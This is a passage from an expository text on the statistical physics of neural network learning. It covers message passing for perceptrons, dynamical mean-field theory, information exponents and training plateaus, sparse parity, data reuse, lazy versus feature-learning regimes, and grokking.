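In a real data set, the restored weight does affect the residuals. The effect on each residual is only of order 1/√N, but the effects add up over αN examples to a contribution that doesn't vanish. Generalised approximate message passing (GAMP) subtracts this feedback. In each round it predicts the weighted sum for every example, removes the part that comes from its own previous round, computes the residuals, and updates its estimate of every weight. A round takes about as much work as multiplying the data matrix by a vector twice. For very large N, the two equations above give the overlap after each round, with the old q determining r and r determining the new q. Mathematicians have proved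 that this recursion, called state evolution, is accurate.

### What is possible and what is reachable

State evolution shows that GAMP's overlap with the teacher rises from q = 0 to the lowest stable solution and stays there, even if q = 1 is also a solution and the data are enough to identify the teacher. The lower solution disappears at α ≈ 1.493. For a perceptron with 1,000 weights, a search through all 2^1000 weight vectors would find the teacher with about 1,245 examples, but GAMP would need about 1,493.

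Barbier and colleagues note that the physicists who calculated the spinodal as 1.493 around 1990 did not connect it with any algorithm. Another early calculation found metastable states up to at least 1.628, which led to speculation that methods based on random sampling would need even more examples than that. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

No one knows whether some other fast algorithm can succeed between 1.249 and 1.493. Barbier and colleagues knew of none and tended to think none exists. *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) states the same conjecture for first-order transitions in general.

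The size of the gap also depends on details unrelated to the student's architecture. When some of the teacher's weights are zero and the rest are Gaussian, the error falls smoothly with α and GAMP achieves the lowest possible error at every α. When the weights are binary and the label depends only on whether the magnitude of the weighted sum exceeds a fixed cut-off, perfect generalisation is possible from α = 1 for a suitable cut-off, but GAMP needs α = 1.566. Barbier and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on this rule, and it learned the rule only approximately, from a much larger training set.

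The storage problem shows why we should be cautious about inferring hardness from the typical solution. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) proves that at every α where solutions exist, almost all of them are isolated, meaning that reaching another solution requires changing a finite fraction of the weights. Li and Schoenbach cite an algorithm by Jo and Lee that provably succeeds below α = 0.327, even though one would expect no algorithm to reach an isolated solution step by step. The algorithm is online, meaning that it fixes the weights one after another and never revises them. Li and Schoenbach prove that the probability of any such algorithm returning an isolated solution tends to zero. The solutions these algorithms find must therefore be atypical, and physicists believe that they lie in rare, well-connected clusters.

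The replica calculation correctly describes almost every solution to this problem, but not the ones that an algorithm finds. The same could be true of networks trained by gradient descent.

### Dynamical mean-field theory

To study gradient descent itself, theorists apply the cavity idea to whole histories. They follow one weight θ(t) through training and replace the rest of the network with its statistical effect on that weight. In schematic form, and without regularisation,

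dθ(t)/dt = a(t) · θ* − ∫₀ᵗ K(t, s) θ(s) ds + u(t).

Here θ* is the corresponding teacher weight, and a(t) is the strength of the pull towards it. The random force u(t) is Gaussian with correlation C(t, s) between times s and t. The integral is a memory term, because past values of this weight affected the network's errors on the training examples, and those errors now affect the weight. A similar equation describes the network's output on one typical training example. The functions a, K and C are initially unknown, so the theorist guesses them, simulates many copies of the single weight and the single example, recomputes the three functions from the averages, and repeats until they stop changing.

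The memory comes from using examples more than once. For a linear student and an input x of length one, a gradient step with learning rate η on the squared error moves the weights along x and multiplies the error on x by 1 − η. The same step changes the output on a new random input in d dimensions by a factor of about √d less, which is 100 when d = 10,000. One-pass training never returns to x, so the larger change there has no later effect, and a few equations for the overlaps are enough. When training reuses x, the output on x already reflects the earlier step, so the theory has to include the training history.

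Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models*, prove equations of this type for targets that depend on the input through only a few directions. The number of examples grows in proportion to d, and each batch contains a vanishing fraction of them. Over one pass's worth of steps, the number of times each example is used follows a Poisson distribution, so some examples are used several times and others not at all. This causes random jumps in an example's output that don't average out even in an infinitely large system. The limit stays the same if the batch size and the learning rate both grow as the same power of the number of examples, as long as each batch remains a vanishing fraction of the data.

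Several older theories are special cases of these equations. With a small learning rate, the equations reduce to gradient flow, the smooth idealisation of gradient descent. With many more examples than dimensions, they reduce to the one-pass equations. In linear regression, quantities such as the squared error evolve as if the noise were Gaussian. Outside these cases, the jumps matter. In simulations, stochastic gradient descent reached minima that generalised differently from those of gradient flow, and the theory predicted the difference. The proof assumes a fixed number of passes through the data as d goes to infinity, so it does not cover escapes from a plateau that take a number of passes that grows with d.

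### Multilayer networks

Until recently, most exact calculations dealt with networks that had very few hidden units, or so many that their internal features hardly changed in training. An early exception is *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (Schwarze and Hertz, 1993), which studies networks whose many hidden units vote on the answer. The error levelled off at a finite value when the number of examples was proportional to the number of inputs, but dropped discontinuously when the number of examples was proportional to the much larger number of weights, so a calculation limited to the smaller amount of data would have missed the transition.

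*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the replica method to networks with several hidden layers, each of a width proportional to the input dimension d. The number of examples is proportional to d², and so to the number of weights. The student has the same architecture as the teacher and makes the best possible use of the data. Below a critical amount of data, it learns only an approximation of the teacher, which is quadratic in the inputs for one hidden layer, and identifies none of the teacher's individual hidden units. Above that amount, the student's hidden units begin to align with particular units of the teacher, or specialise. This happens in a single transition if the teacher's units all contribute equally to the output, and in a sequence of transitions, starting with the strongest units, if their contributions differ. Layers near the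 input specialise with less data than layers near the output.

When the teacher's output weights took discrete values, the training algorithms that Barbier and colleagues tested, including the widely used optimiser ADAM, tended to get stuck in unspecialised solutions that the theory also predicts. They argue that for many targets the time needed to specialise grows exponentially with d. A network trained on such a target could have enough data to learn an ability and still show no sign of it after any practical amount of training.

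Their derivation is not rigorous, and it assumes that the outputs of the teacher and of several independently drawn students on a new input are jointly Gaussian, which they checked in simulations with d = 300. For three or more hidden layers, they also restrict the activation function in a way that rules out the standard choices, because the number of order parameters would otherwise grow too quickly. The theory describes trained networks but not the training process. Barbier and colleagues hope that some of their findings carry over to language models, whose developers also increase parameters and data in equal proportion, but that similarity concerns only the ratio of parameters to data.

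### What is proved and what the assumptions leave out

| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| Binary perceptron stores 0.833 random labels per weight | Proved when inputs may lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary |
| Teacher identifiable from about 1.249 examples per weight | Formula proved; the number comes from numerical evaluation without formal error bounds |
| GAMP succeeds from about 1.493 | State evolution proved; number evaluated in the same way |
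| No fast algorithm succeeds between those two values | Conjecture |
| Dynamical equations for multi-pass training | Proved for a fixed number of passes |
| Specialisation in multilayer networks | Replica calculation with numerical support |

Nearly all of these results assume inputs with independent random coordinates. Real data are correlated, and the structure of language is probably much of what a language model learns. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues extended their one-hidden-layer theory to correlated Gaussian inputs and found that it also matched results on images of handwritten digits. This is encouraging, but the theory is still far from covering text. The calculations also hold ratios such as examples per weight fixed as the system grows. Someone applying them to a real network has to choose which ratio to fix, and as with the committee machines, that choice can determine whether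 there is a transition.

### Learning the methods

The noisy perceptron is a good first exercise because it needs only calculus and a plot of f(q), which can be checked against the values 1.70 and 2.08. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) goes from this limit to the annealed approximation and then to replicas, which is also a sensible order for a learner. The next result to derive is the annealed threshold of 1.448.

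The replica method requires fluency with multivariate Gaussian integrals and the saddle-point approximation, and the habit of checking a solution's entropy and stability. *Spin Glass Theory and Beyond* (1987), by Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro, is the classic text on the method, and Engel and Van den Broeck's *Statistical Mechanics of Learning* (2001) applies it to neural networks. *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) introduces the teacher-student perceptron step by step. A good next exercise is to work through Krauth and Mézard's ten-page paper and find the negative entropy above 0.83. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) helps show how the methods fit together, because its appendices contain a full replica calculation, the message-passing updates and a proof for the same model.

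The cavity method requires tracking which terms are of order 1/√N and which of them add up. The best test is to program GAMP for a few thousand binary weights, compare the overlap in each round with state evolution, and look for the change near 1.49. Zdeborová and Krzakala's review covers the necessary background. Dynamical mean-field theory also requires knowledge of stochastic processes and response functions, which are the derivatives of a weight's present value with respect to past forces. Linear regression is the place to begin because its equations become deterministic integral equations that a short program can solve. For nonlinear models, Fan and Wang have released code that simulates their equations.

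## Why training stalls and then drops in multi-index and parity problems

When training uses each example only once, a few equations for the overlaps describe the whole run. In these equations, the loss can stay almost constant for most of the run and then fall quickly, even though the training procedure doesn't change. This can happen just because a randomly initialised student gets very little information about which way to move, without a metastable state like the one that traps message passing in the binary perceptron.

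### From a flat loss to an escape time

The simplest case is a single-index model, a target that depends on a high-dimensional input through only one direction. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) uses inputs x with d independent standard Gaussian coordinates and labels y = f(v·x), where f is a known function and v is an unknown unit vector. The student computes f(w·x), where its weight vector w also has length one. For each new example, it takes a gradient step on the squared error and rescales w to length one. The order parameter is the overlap m = w·v.

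Averaged over inputs, the loss depends on w only through m:

loss(m) = 2 Σⱼ uⱼ² (1 − m^j) + constant.

Here uⱼ is the correlation between f and the j-th Hermite polynomial. These polynomials begin x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x (up to a scale factor) and are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution. The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which uⱼ is not zero. If k = 1, the loss slopes downwards at m = 0. If k is larger, the first k − 1 derivatives of the loss are zero there, so the loss is nearly flat where the student starts.

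ReLU and sigmoid have k = 1, and x² and |x| have k = 2. Small changes to f can change k. For example, x³ has k = 1 because the average of x³ · x is 3. Subtracting 3x cancels that correlation, so x³ − 3x has k = 3.

While m is small, a step changes it on average by (δ/d) · c · m^(k−1), where δ is the step size and c a constant. With time measured in units of d/(cδ) steps, this becomes

dm/dt = m^(k−1).

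A random direction in d dimensions has an overlap m of about 1/√d with v, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000. For k = 1, the overlap grows at a constant rate and reaches order one after about one time unit. For k = 2, it grows exponentially and reaches order one after ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units. For k = 3, m = 1/(100 − t), so this takes about 100 units. For k = 4, it takes about 5,000 units.

For example, when k = 3 and the target is x³ − 3x, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to 1 − m³.

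| Time | Overlap m | Share of the removable loss that is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.0008% |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 0.50 | 12.5% |

The simplified equation leaves out the slowing of growth near m = 1. Nine tenths of the way through the plateau, the loss has fallen by a thousandth. The loss exaggerates the change because m³ stays tiny until m is large, much as exact match exaggerates change for long answers. But a plot of the overlap itself would also show a long flat stretch and a steep rise, so a better metric would soften the jump here without removing it.

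The quantity 1/m falls linearly from 100 towards zero. With early measurements of the overlap m, one could extend the line to zero to find the escape time, much as physicists find a magnet's critical temperature by extrapolating its inverse susceptibility from higher temperatures. However, measuring m requires knowing v.

### How many examples the escape takes

The time unit contains the step size, so it might seem that larger steps would shorten the plateau at no cost. Noise prevents this. Each example gives a gradient that differs from the average one, which shifts m randomly by about δ/d. After T steps these shifts add up to about δ√T/d. To keep them from swamping the initial overlap of 1/√d, T can be at most about d/δ². The signal, however, needs about d^(k/2)/δ steps to lift m off the plateau when k is 3 or more. Both conditions hold only if δ is no larger than about d^(1−k/2), and then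 the escape takes

T ≈ d^(k−1)

steps, each with a new example. For d = 10,000 and k = 3, the step size must be about 0.01 and the escape needs some 100 million examples. A target with k = 1 needs about 10,000.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that these rates are correct up to logarithmic factors: about d examples for k = 1, d log d for k = 2, and d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. For k ≥ 2, the share of the data that the student uses after leaving the plateau tends to zero as d grows. In their simulations with d = 3,000, students that started with an overlap of 0.5 learned x³ − 3x within 500 examples per dimension and followed nearly identical curves. For random starts, the researchers had to plot 30,000 examples per dimension, and the runs left the plateau at different times. That variation would also make any early extrapolation of 1/m less precise.

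The plateau depends on the student as well as the target. If the student uses an activation function g that differs from f, each uⱼ² in the loss is replaced by the product of the two functions' coefficients. Suppose f contains only the second and fourth Hermite polynomials. If g lacks the second, the exponent is 4 instead of 2, and the student needs about d³ examples. If the second coefficients of f and g have opposite signs, m = 0 can become a local minimum, which the student doesn't leave in time polynomial in d. Even when g matches f, if k is odd and m starts negative, training first moves m towards zero, where the average gradient vanishes if k is 3 or more.

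### Staircases and leaps

A multi-index model has several relevant directions, and learning one of them can make the next one easier. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three unknown bits among d random bits, each +1 or −1:

z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

A two-layer network can learn z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d, but it needs more to learn z₁z₂z₃ alone, even though the first function has more terms. The term z₁ correlates directly with one input bit, so the network finds that bit quickly. Once its hidden units respond to z₁, the term z₁z₂ gives a usable signal about z₂, and then z₁z₂z₃ gives one about z₃. With z₁z₂z₃ alone, the network has to find all three bits together.

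Abbe and colleagues prove that a network with very many hidden units, trained in one pass through the data, can learn a function from order d examples only if the function has such a staircase, meaning its terms can be listed so that each adds at most one new bit. The condition is also nearly sufficient, with exceptions for special coefficients that make the function too symmetric.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend this to functions with larger gaps between their terms. The leap of a function is the largest number of new bits that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. For Gaussian inputs, each new direction counts as many times as the degree of its Hermite polynomial, so in a single-index model with one Hermite polynomial the leap equals the information exponent. They conjecture that one-pass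 training takes about d^(leap−1) steps, or about d if the leap is 1. A product of six bits would then take about d⁵ steps. Adding the product of the first three bits to the target would reduce this to about d², and adding all the shorter products (z₁, z₁z₂ and so on) would reduce it to about d.

Each leap produces its own plateau. In one experiment, with d = 100 and a network of 300 hidden units, the target was a sum of four products containing the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant bits. The test error fell in separate drops as the network learned the first bit in roughly d steps, the next two groups of four in about d³ steps each, and the last group of five in about d⁴. Between drops the network sits near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss isn't at a minimum, so theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

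The experiment used ordinary training, but the proofs cover only a class of Gaussian targets and two-layer networks whose layers train one after the other, with a step that limits the size of the weights. Abbe and colleagues prove the separate plateau lengths only for leaps that grow during training, and with a varying step size. The general formula remains a conjecture.

The staircase suggests that an ability could appear late and suddenly in a large system because the gradient carries no noticeable signal about it until its prerequisites are in place. It also shows that a task's difficulty in isolation can be a poor guide to when a network will learn it, since the same product of six bits takes d⁵ steps or d steps to learn, depending on what else the training target contains.

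### Sparse parity

A target made of a single product is a sparse parity. The label depends on whether an unknown set of k bits, out of n random ones, contains an even or odd number of −1s. In principle, a learner needs very few examples to identify the set. For n = 30 and k = 4 there are 27,405 candidate sets, and each label rules out about half of those that remain, so about 15 examples are enough. The difficulty is computational. A guess that contains three of the four correct bits and one wrong one has zero correlation with the label, so a learner that relies on correlations cannot detect that the guess is close. Algorithms that access the data only through noisy averages, known as statistical-query algorithms, need on the order of n^k queries.

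Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested whether ordinary networks can solve this problem anyway. They trained fifteen configurations on all combinations of n = 10, 20 and 30 with k = 2, 3 and 4. These included two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units, single neurons with zigzag or sine-shaped activation functions, and networks that multiply k weighted sums. Batch sizes ranged from 1 to 1,024, with three kinds of random initialisation and three loss functions. Every configuration solved the task for every n and k within 100,000 steps, under the lenient criterion that a fifth of 25 runs succeed at the best of four learning rates. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. Small transformers also learned parities, but only with batches of at least 16.

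Nearly all the training curves showed a long plateau followed by a rapid drop. One explanation would be that the random steps of stochastic gradient descent amount to a blind search that eventually hits the right set. Several observations contradict this:

- A blind search sometimes succeeds early by luck, but none of a million runs finished in much less than the typical time.
- Runs with the same initial weights took similar times even when they saw different examples, so the starting point matters more than later chance.
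- Wider networks should finish a blind search sooner because they make more attempts in parallel, but beyond a certain width the time stopped falling.

The exponent also worsened at larger n, which would not happen in an exhaustive search. This worsening is a reason not to extrapolate from 30 bits to thousands.

Barak and colleagues explain the success by a small difference in the average gradient. For a single ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1, the gradient on the weight of a relevant bit depends on the correlation between the majority vote of all n bits and the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits. For an irrelevant bit, the product contains k + 1 bits, and its correlation with the majority is smaller. For even k and odd n, the two correlations differ by an amount of order n^(−(k−1)/2). With n = 101 and k = 4, the difference is about 0.001, and averaging away the noise takes on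 the order of n^(k−1), or a million, examples. A Gaussian target with information exponent k requires the same number. Their full convergence proof for two-layer networks requires a special initialisation and batches of about n^k examples, so it doesn't explain the successes with small batches.

They also analysed an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums. Each sum is over its own block of b inputs, one of which is relevant. If all weights start at 1, each relevant weight a obeys da/dt = a^(k−1), the same equation as the overlap. For k ≥ 3, all but a fraction of order b^(1−k/2) of the training time passes before the error falls below 49 per cent. Ignoring constants, the drop takes about one per cent of the training time when k = 4 and b = 100. How the drop narrows as the dimension grows also matters when distinguishing a real transition from a steep curve.

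If the gradient amplifies the right weights all along, something in the network should change during the plateau. Barak and colleagues measured the largest distance any weight had moved since the start of training. It rose steadily while the loss and accuracy stayed flat, and it distinguished training on a parity from training on random labels. They call this hidden progress. Unlike the overlap with a teacher, this measure can be computed without knowing the answer, but using it to forecast when the loss will drop would require knowing how far the weights must move first.

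Training doesn't always plateau. In two of the fifteen configurations, the wider networks with polynomial activation functions, the error began to fall immediately and roughly linearly. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't depend on the target alone.

### Batch size and repeated data

The length of a plateau depends on whether one counts steps or examples. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning and Information Exponents*, show that larger batches reduce the number of steps proportionally, up to a batch size of about d^(k/2), without changing the total number of examples. Averaging over a batch reduces the noise, which permits a larger step. For d = 10,000 and k = 3, the 100 million examples can be spread over 100 steps of a million examples each, a millionfold fewer steps than training on one example at a time. Beyond that batch size, the number of steps stops falling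 because a term in the squared error that depends on the student's own output begins to dominate. A loss that measures only the correlation between output and label lacks this term, so even larger batches continue to reduce the number of steps.

Reusing data has a larger effect. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, simulated a one-neuron student with d = 5,000 and a batch of 15,000 examples. For the target x³ − 3x, the student's weights clearly overlapped with the right direction after two gradient steps on the same batch, but not after steps on fresh batches. The paper proves that reuse has this effect for a broad class of targets when the batch size is proportional to d. This refuted a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that, even with reuse, the number of examples must grow as d^(leap/2) for leaps above 2.

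Reusing an example helps because the first step changes the student's output on that example by an amount that depends on its label. The next gradient on the example then includes the label a second time, so the update contains terms in y² and y³ as well as y. For y = x³ − 3x, the average of y · x is zero, but the average of y³ · x is 324. The cubed label therefore has an information exponent of 1, and the student can find the direction without a long search.

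The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. It is 1 for x³ − 3x. For an even function, such as the fourth Hermite polynomial x⁴ − 6x² + 3, it is at least 2, because every function of y is then also even in x and so uncorrelated with x. Dandi and colleagues found that neither fresh nor repeated batches revealed the direction of the fourth Hermite target in any fixed number of steps. Repetition still helps in such cases if training runs longer. For polynomial targets, taking two steps on each example with suitable learning rates reduces the number of examples needed to about d, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas one-pass training on the fourth Hermite polynomial needs about d³.

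### Learning rate

*From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) shows that reuse helps only if the learning rate is large enough. The terms in y² and y³ come from the earlier step's update, so a small learning rate in that step makes them negligible, and the information exponent again determines how many samples training needs.

They obtain a similar effect without two steps on the same weights. Their algorithm first updates the output weight on an example, with learning rate η, and then updates the hidden weights on that example. The second update contains a term η · y², and for the target x³ − 3x the squared label has an exponent of 2. The number of examples needed is then about

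min(d², d/η²),

again apart from logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000, any η below 0.01 gives about 100 million examples, η = 0.1 gives a million, and η = 1 gives 10,000. Simulations with d = 50 showed the predicted shape, a flat stretch followed by a decline as 1/η². Tsiolis and colleagues call the change at η ≈ 1/√d a phase transition. The cost doesn't jump there, but its dependence on the learning rate changes abruptly. Ordinary one-pass training, with a single gradient step per example, has no such transition.

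The effect of reusing all the data at an extremely small learning rate is less clear. Dandi and colleagues expected repetition to still help in that limit. Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best guarantees known for that limit still depend on the information exponent, which suggests that the benefit may vanish.

### Lower bounds for ordinary training

Ben Arous and colleagues proved their lower bound for weights confined to a sphere and for very small steps. Many other lower bounds concern statistical-query algorithms, in which an adversary may choose the noise. The actual noise in gradient descent may be more benign. Relying on these bounds is risky because they imply that learning parities of unrestricted size is infeasible, yet other researchers have built an artificial network that learns them by stochastic gradient descent.

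Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, avoid both restrictions. They study standard training on one new example at a time, with learning rates up to about 1/√d. While the weights are poorly aligned with the relevant directions, the average gradient is much smaller than the noise, so the weights move almost like a random walk. A random walk has no preferred direction, so the weights' overlap with any particular direction stays near 1/√d. For Gaussian inputs and the correlation loss, they prove that two-layer networks need at least about d^(k−1) examples for k ≥ 2. The same holds for deeper networks if rare, very large values do not dominate the gradients. The long plateau is therefore not just a result of the earlier proofs' simplifications. The bound does not apply to repeated data, so it is consistent with the faster methods.

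Barzilai and Shamir also give an example where a low information exponent is misleading. The target sin(u·x) has k = 1, but if the vector u has length √d, the function oscillates so rapidly that the average gradient is exponentially small in d. With a small learning rate, a two-layer network of moderate width makes almost no progress in exp(d^(1/3)) steps. The counts based on k apply to targets whose shape stays fixed as d grows.

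### Gaussian inputs and fair bits

All these exponents depend on both the target and the input distribution. The target x³ − 3x has k = 3 only because a standard Gaussian has a variance of exactly one. If the variance is 1.1, the average of (x³ − 3x) · x is 0.33 instead of zero, and the exponent falls to 1. The exponent for parity likewise depends on the bits being fair. If each bit is +1 with probability 0.6, its mean is 0.2, and the parity of three bits has a covariance of about 0.04 with each relevant bit and none with the others, however large n is. A network can then find the relevant bits one by one, and the amount of training needed no longer grows as n². Barak and colleagues cite several studies in which networks learn parities efficiently from non-uniform inputs, and they deliberately chose uniform bits as a hard case.

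Barzilai and Shamir note that most functions have an information exponent of 1 or 2 even for Gaussian inputs. Plateaus that grow as a high power of d therefore require targets with unusual cancellations. Real inputs are correlated and have unequal variances, which will often spoil these cancellations, though a weak remaining correlation can still leave a long plateau at finite size. The exponents therefore can't be applied to language models, but the mechanism may still apply. In this mechanism, a signal too weak to affect the loss grows with what the network has already learned. Barak and colleagues leave open how far tasks such as language processing and program synthesis contain subtasks that resemble parity.

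## Kernel-like training, feature learning and delayed generalisation

A network has to change what its hidden units respond to when it learns a parity or a single-index target, but it can fit its training data while those units barely change. Training then follows a linear equation that produces no plateaus, so it is a useful baseline for judging when a sudden improvement needs a special explanation.

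### Training with fixed features

Let f(w, x) be the output of a network with weights w on an input x. Close to the initial weights w₀,

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in w. The derivatives act as fixed features, and training only decides how much weight to give each of them. A network is in the lazy regime if this approximation holds for the whole of training.

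The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′), measures how much a gradient step on x′ changes the output on x. With squared error and a small learning rate, the vector r of errors on the training examples obeys

dr/dt = −K r,

where K is now the table of kernel values for all pairs of examples. The part of r along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt), so a component with a hundredth of the eigenvalue takes a hundred times as long to learn. The training loss is a sum of such exponentials. It falls fastest at the start and only ever slows down.

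Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, show that the scale of the output determines whether training is lazy. If the network's initial output is zero and we multiply its output by a large constant α, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the labels. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by order 1/α, and the output stays within order 1/α of the linear approximation. Large initial weights have the same effect in many architectures. Increasing the width can also make training lazy, depending on the normalisation. A two-layer network that divides the sum over its m hidden units by √m becomes lazy as m grows, while one that divides by m keeps learning features at any width.

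Lazy networks train reliably but often generalise poorly. When Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks on labels from a teacher network with three hidden units, larger initial weights led to worse performance on new inputs. Standard image-recognition networks also got worse as they became lazy, eventually performing no better than some classical linear methods. Zhao therefore warns that a theorem about the lazy regime may explain why training converges without explaining feature learning.

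### When features and readout grow together

Two weights in a row are enough to show the difference. Let f(x) = a · b · x, where b is the feature weight and a is the readout weight, and let the target be x itself, with inputs of mean square one. Gradient descent on half the squared error gives

da/dt = b(1 − ab), db/dt = a(1 − ab),

so the product s = ab obeys ds/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − s). The factor a² + b² is the tangent kernel.

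If training starts from a = 10 and b = 0, b only has to rise to about 0.1, so the kernel changes by just 0.02 per cent and the error decays exponentially from the first step. If training starts from a = b = 0.01, the kernel grows ten-thousandfold, from 0.0002 to 2. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so the feature and the readout speed up each other's growth. The output reaches 1 per cent of the target at time 2.3, 10 per cent at 3.5 and 90 per cent at 5.7. The early growth is exponential, as it is for a target with information exponent 2.

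Many training plots use a logarithmic time axis, on which even exponential decay looks like a step. The step is sharper when the initial weights are small. Going from 10 to 90 per cent takes a 22-fold increase in training time with a fixed kernel, but a 1.6-fold increase in this example with small initial weights. That second ratio approaches one as the initial weights shrink.

Fixed features can also produce steps when the amount of data varies. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) cites results that a tangent kernel needs about D^k examples to learn a polynomial of degree k in D dimensions. For D = 100, it learns the linear part of a target from about 100 examples, the quadratic part from about 10,000 and the cubic part from about a million. More data between these points helps little, so the test error forms a staircase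 when plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples. Such a staircase is therefore not evidence that the network has learned new features.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* the first cases of grokking, or delayed generalisation, in small transformers trained to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One task was division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97. Each number was a separate symbol that carried no information about its size, and the training set contained half of the 9,312 possible equations. Accuracy on these equations was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect.

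The metric did not create this delay. The loss on the held-out equations rose until about step 100,000 and then fell.

The delay grows sharply as the training set shrinks. In a task on combining permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table in the training set, removing one percentage point of the table from that set increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the time by five to eight. With larger training sets, the training and validation curves stayed closer together. Power and colleagues also found that weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training method. However, the million-step run on division used no weight decay.

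### A transition from lazy to rich training

Kumar and colleagues propose that the network first fits the training data in the lazy regime and learns useful features only later, in what theorists also call the rich regime. They demonstrate this with a two-layer network with N hidden units and a quadratic target:

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h², y = ½(β·x)².

The inputs have D independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/D, and β is the unknown direction. The constant α sets the output scale, and ε determines how well the initial features suit a quadratic target. Under the initial kernel, linear functions have eigenvalue 1/D and quadratic ones 2ε²/D². (The paper prints ε here, but its kernel formula gives ε².) For D = 100 and ε = 0.5, a lazy network therefore needs about 20,000 examples to learn the target, whereas a network that can turn its hidden weights towards β needs a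 number closer to D. Kumar and colleagues predicted and found grokking for training sets between these sizes.

When α is large, the network first fits the labels with its existing features, which are mostly linear. The target has no linear part, so the test error rises. After one or two thousand steps, the hidden weights begin to align with β and the test error drops. Kumar and colleagues support this account by writing the test error as an exact sum of three terms, which depend on the overall size of the weights, their misalignment with β and the leftover linear part. The linear term causes the early peak, and better alignment causes the later fall. The readout weights are fixed in this model, so the reinforcement happens in the hidden layer. Because φ has a quadratic part, a hidden unit that is already partly aligned with β gets a stronger push towards it.

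Raising α lengthens the delay continuously, and a small enough α removes it. Kumar and colleagues scaled the learning rate by 1/α² to keep the initial speed of learning the same, so the delay is not just slower training. Lowering ε also lengthens the delay, but the network reaches a lower test error because its poor initial features force it to learn better ones. In another experiment, they kept the inputs and architecture fixed and used eigenvectors of the initial kernel as labels. The network generalised immediately when the labels were the top eigenvector, grokked on the 70th, and never generalised on the 100th.

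They then changed α in three settings already used to study grokking. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had produced grokking on images of handwritten digits by enlarging the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues made it disappear by lowering α, without changing those weights. They could also shorten or lengthen the delay in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, and in a student network whose initial weights were twice the normal size. The transformer result is harder to interpret because it used cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and with that loss α also affects how soon the gradient fades on examples the network already gets right.

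These experiments are strong evidence that the speed of feature learning controls the delay, because they vary that speed directly. They do not provide a formula for how much data or training time is needed before generalisation begins. They also do not establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense, since the delay varies smoothly with α.

### A mixed phase of specialised and unspecialised units

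*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) studies networks that train with weight decay and added noise until they reach equilibrium. It derives a phase transition that occurs as the amount of data, the noise or the width varies, rather than over training time. In one of its two models, the target is a linear function of a single direction w* plus a smaller cubic term in the same direction. The order parameter Φ is the overlap between w* and the weights of one hidden unit. The probability of a given Φ is proportional to exp(−d · S(Φ)), where d is the input dimension and S doesn't grow with d, so for large d almost every unit sits near a global minimum of S.

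With little data or strong noise, that lowest point is Φ = 0, and no unit has specialised. At a critical value, minima near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become equally low. Rubin and colleagues call the transition first-order because a unit is in one state or the other, and the minimum at zero doesn't shift gradually towards the other two as the magnetisation does in a cooling magnet.

Only some units switch at first, because specialised units reduce the error that drives specialisation. Rubin and colleagues compare this to water vapour in a shrinking container, where the pressure drops as droplets form, and condensation stops until the container shrinks further. The network likewise enters a mixed phase of specialised and unspecialised units. With more data or less noise, the share of specialised units rises until all have switched. Each unit therefore switches abruptly, while the network's average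 output bends at the start of the mixed phase and then changes continuously. The first-order transition would be hard to recognise from test scores alone.

Their other model learns modular addition using a hidden layer that squares its inputs. The theory treats each wave-like pattern over the numbers separately and gives the same three phases. For numbers modulo 401, the mixed phase begins when the noise parameter falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the error falls by 30 per cent over that range.

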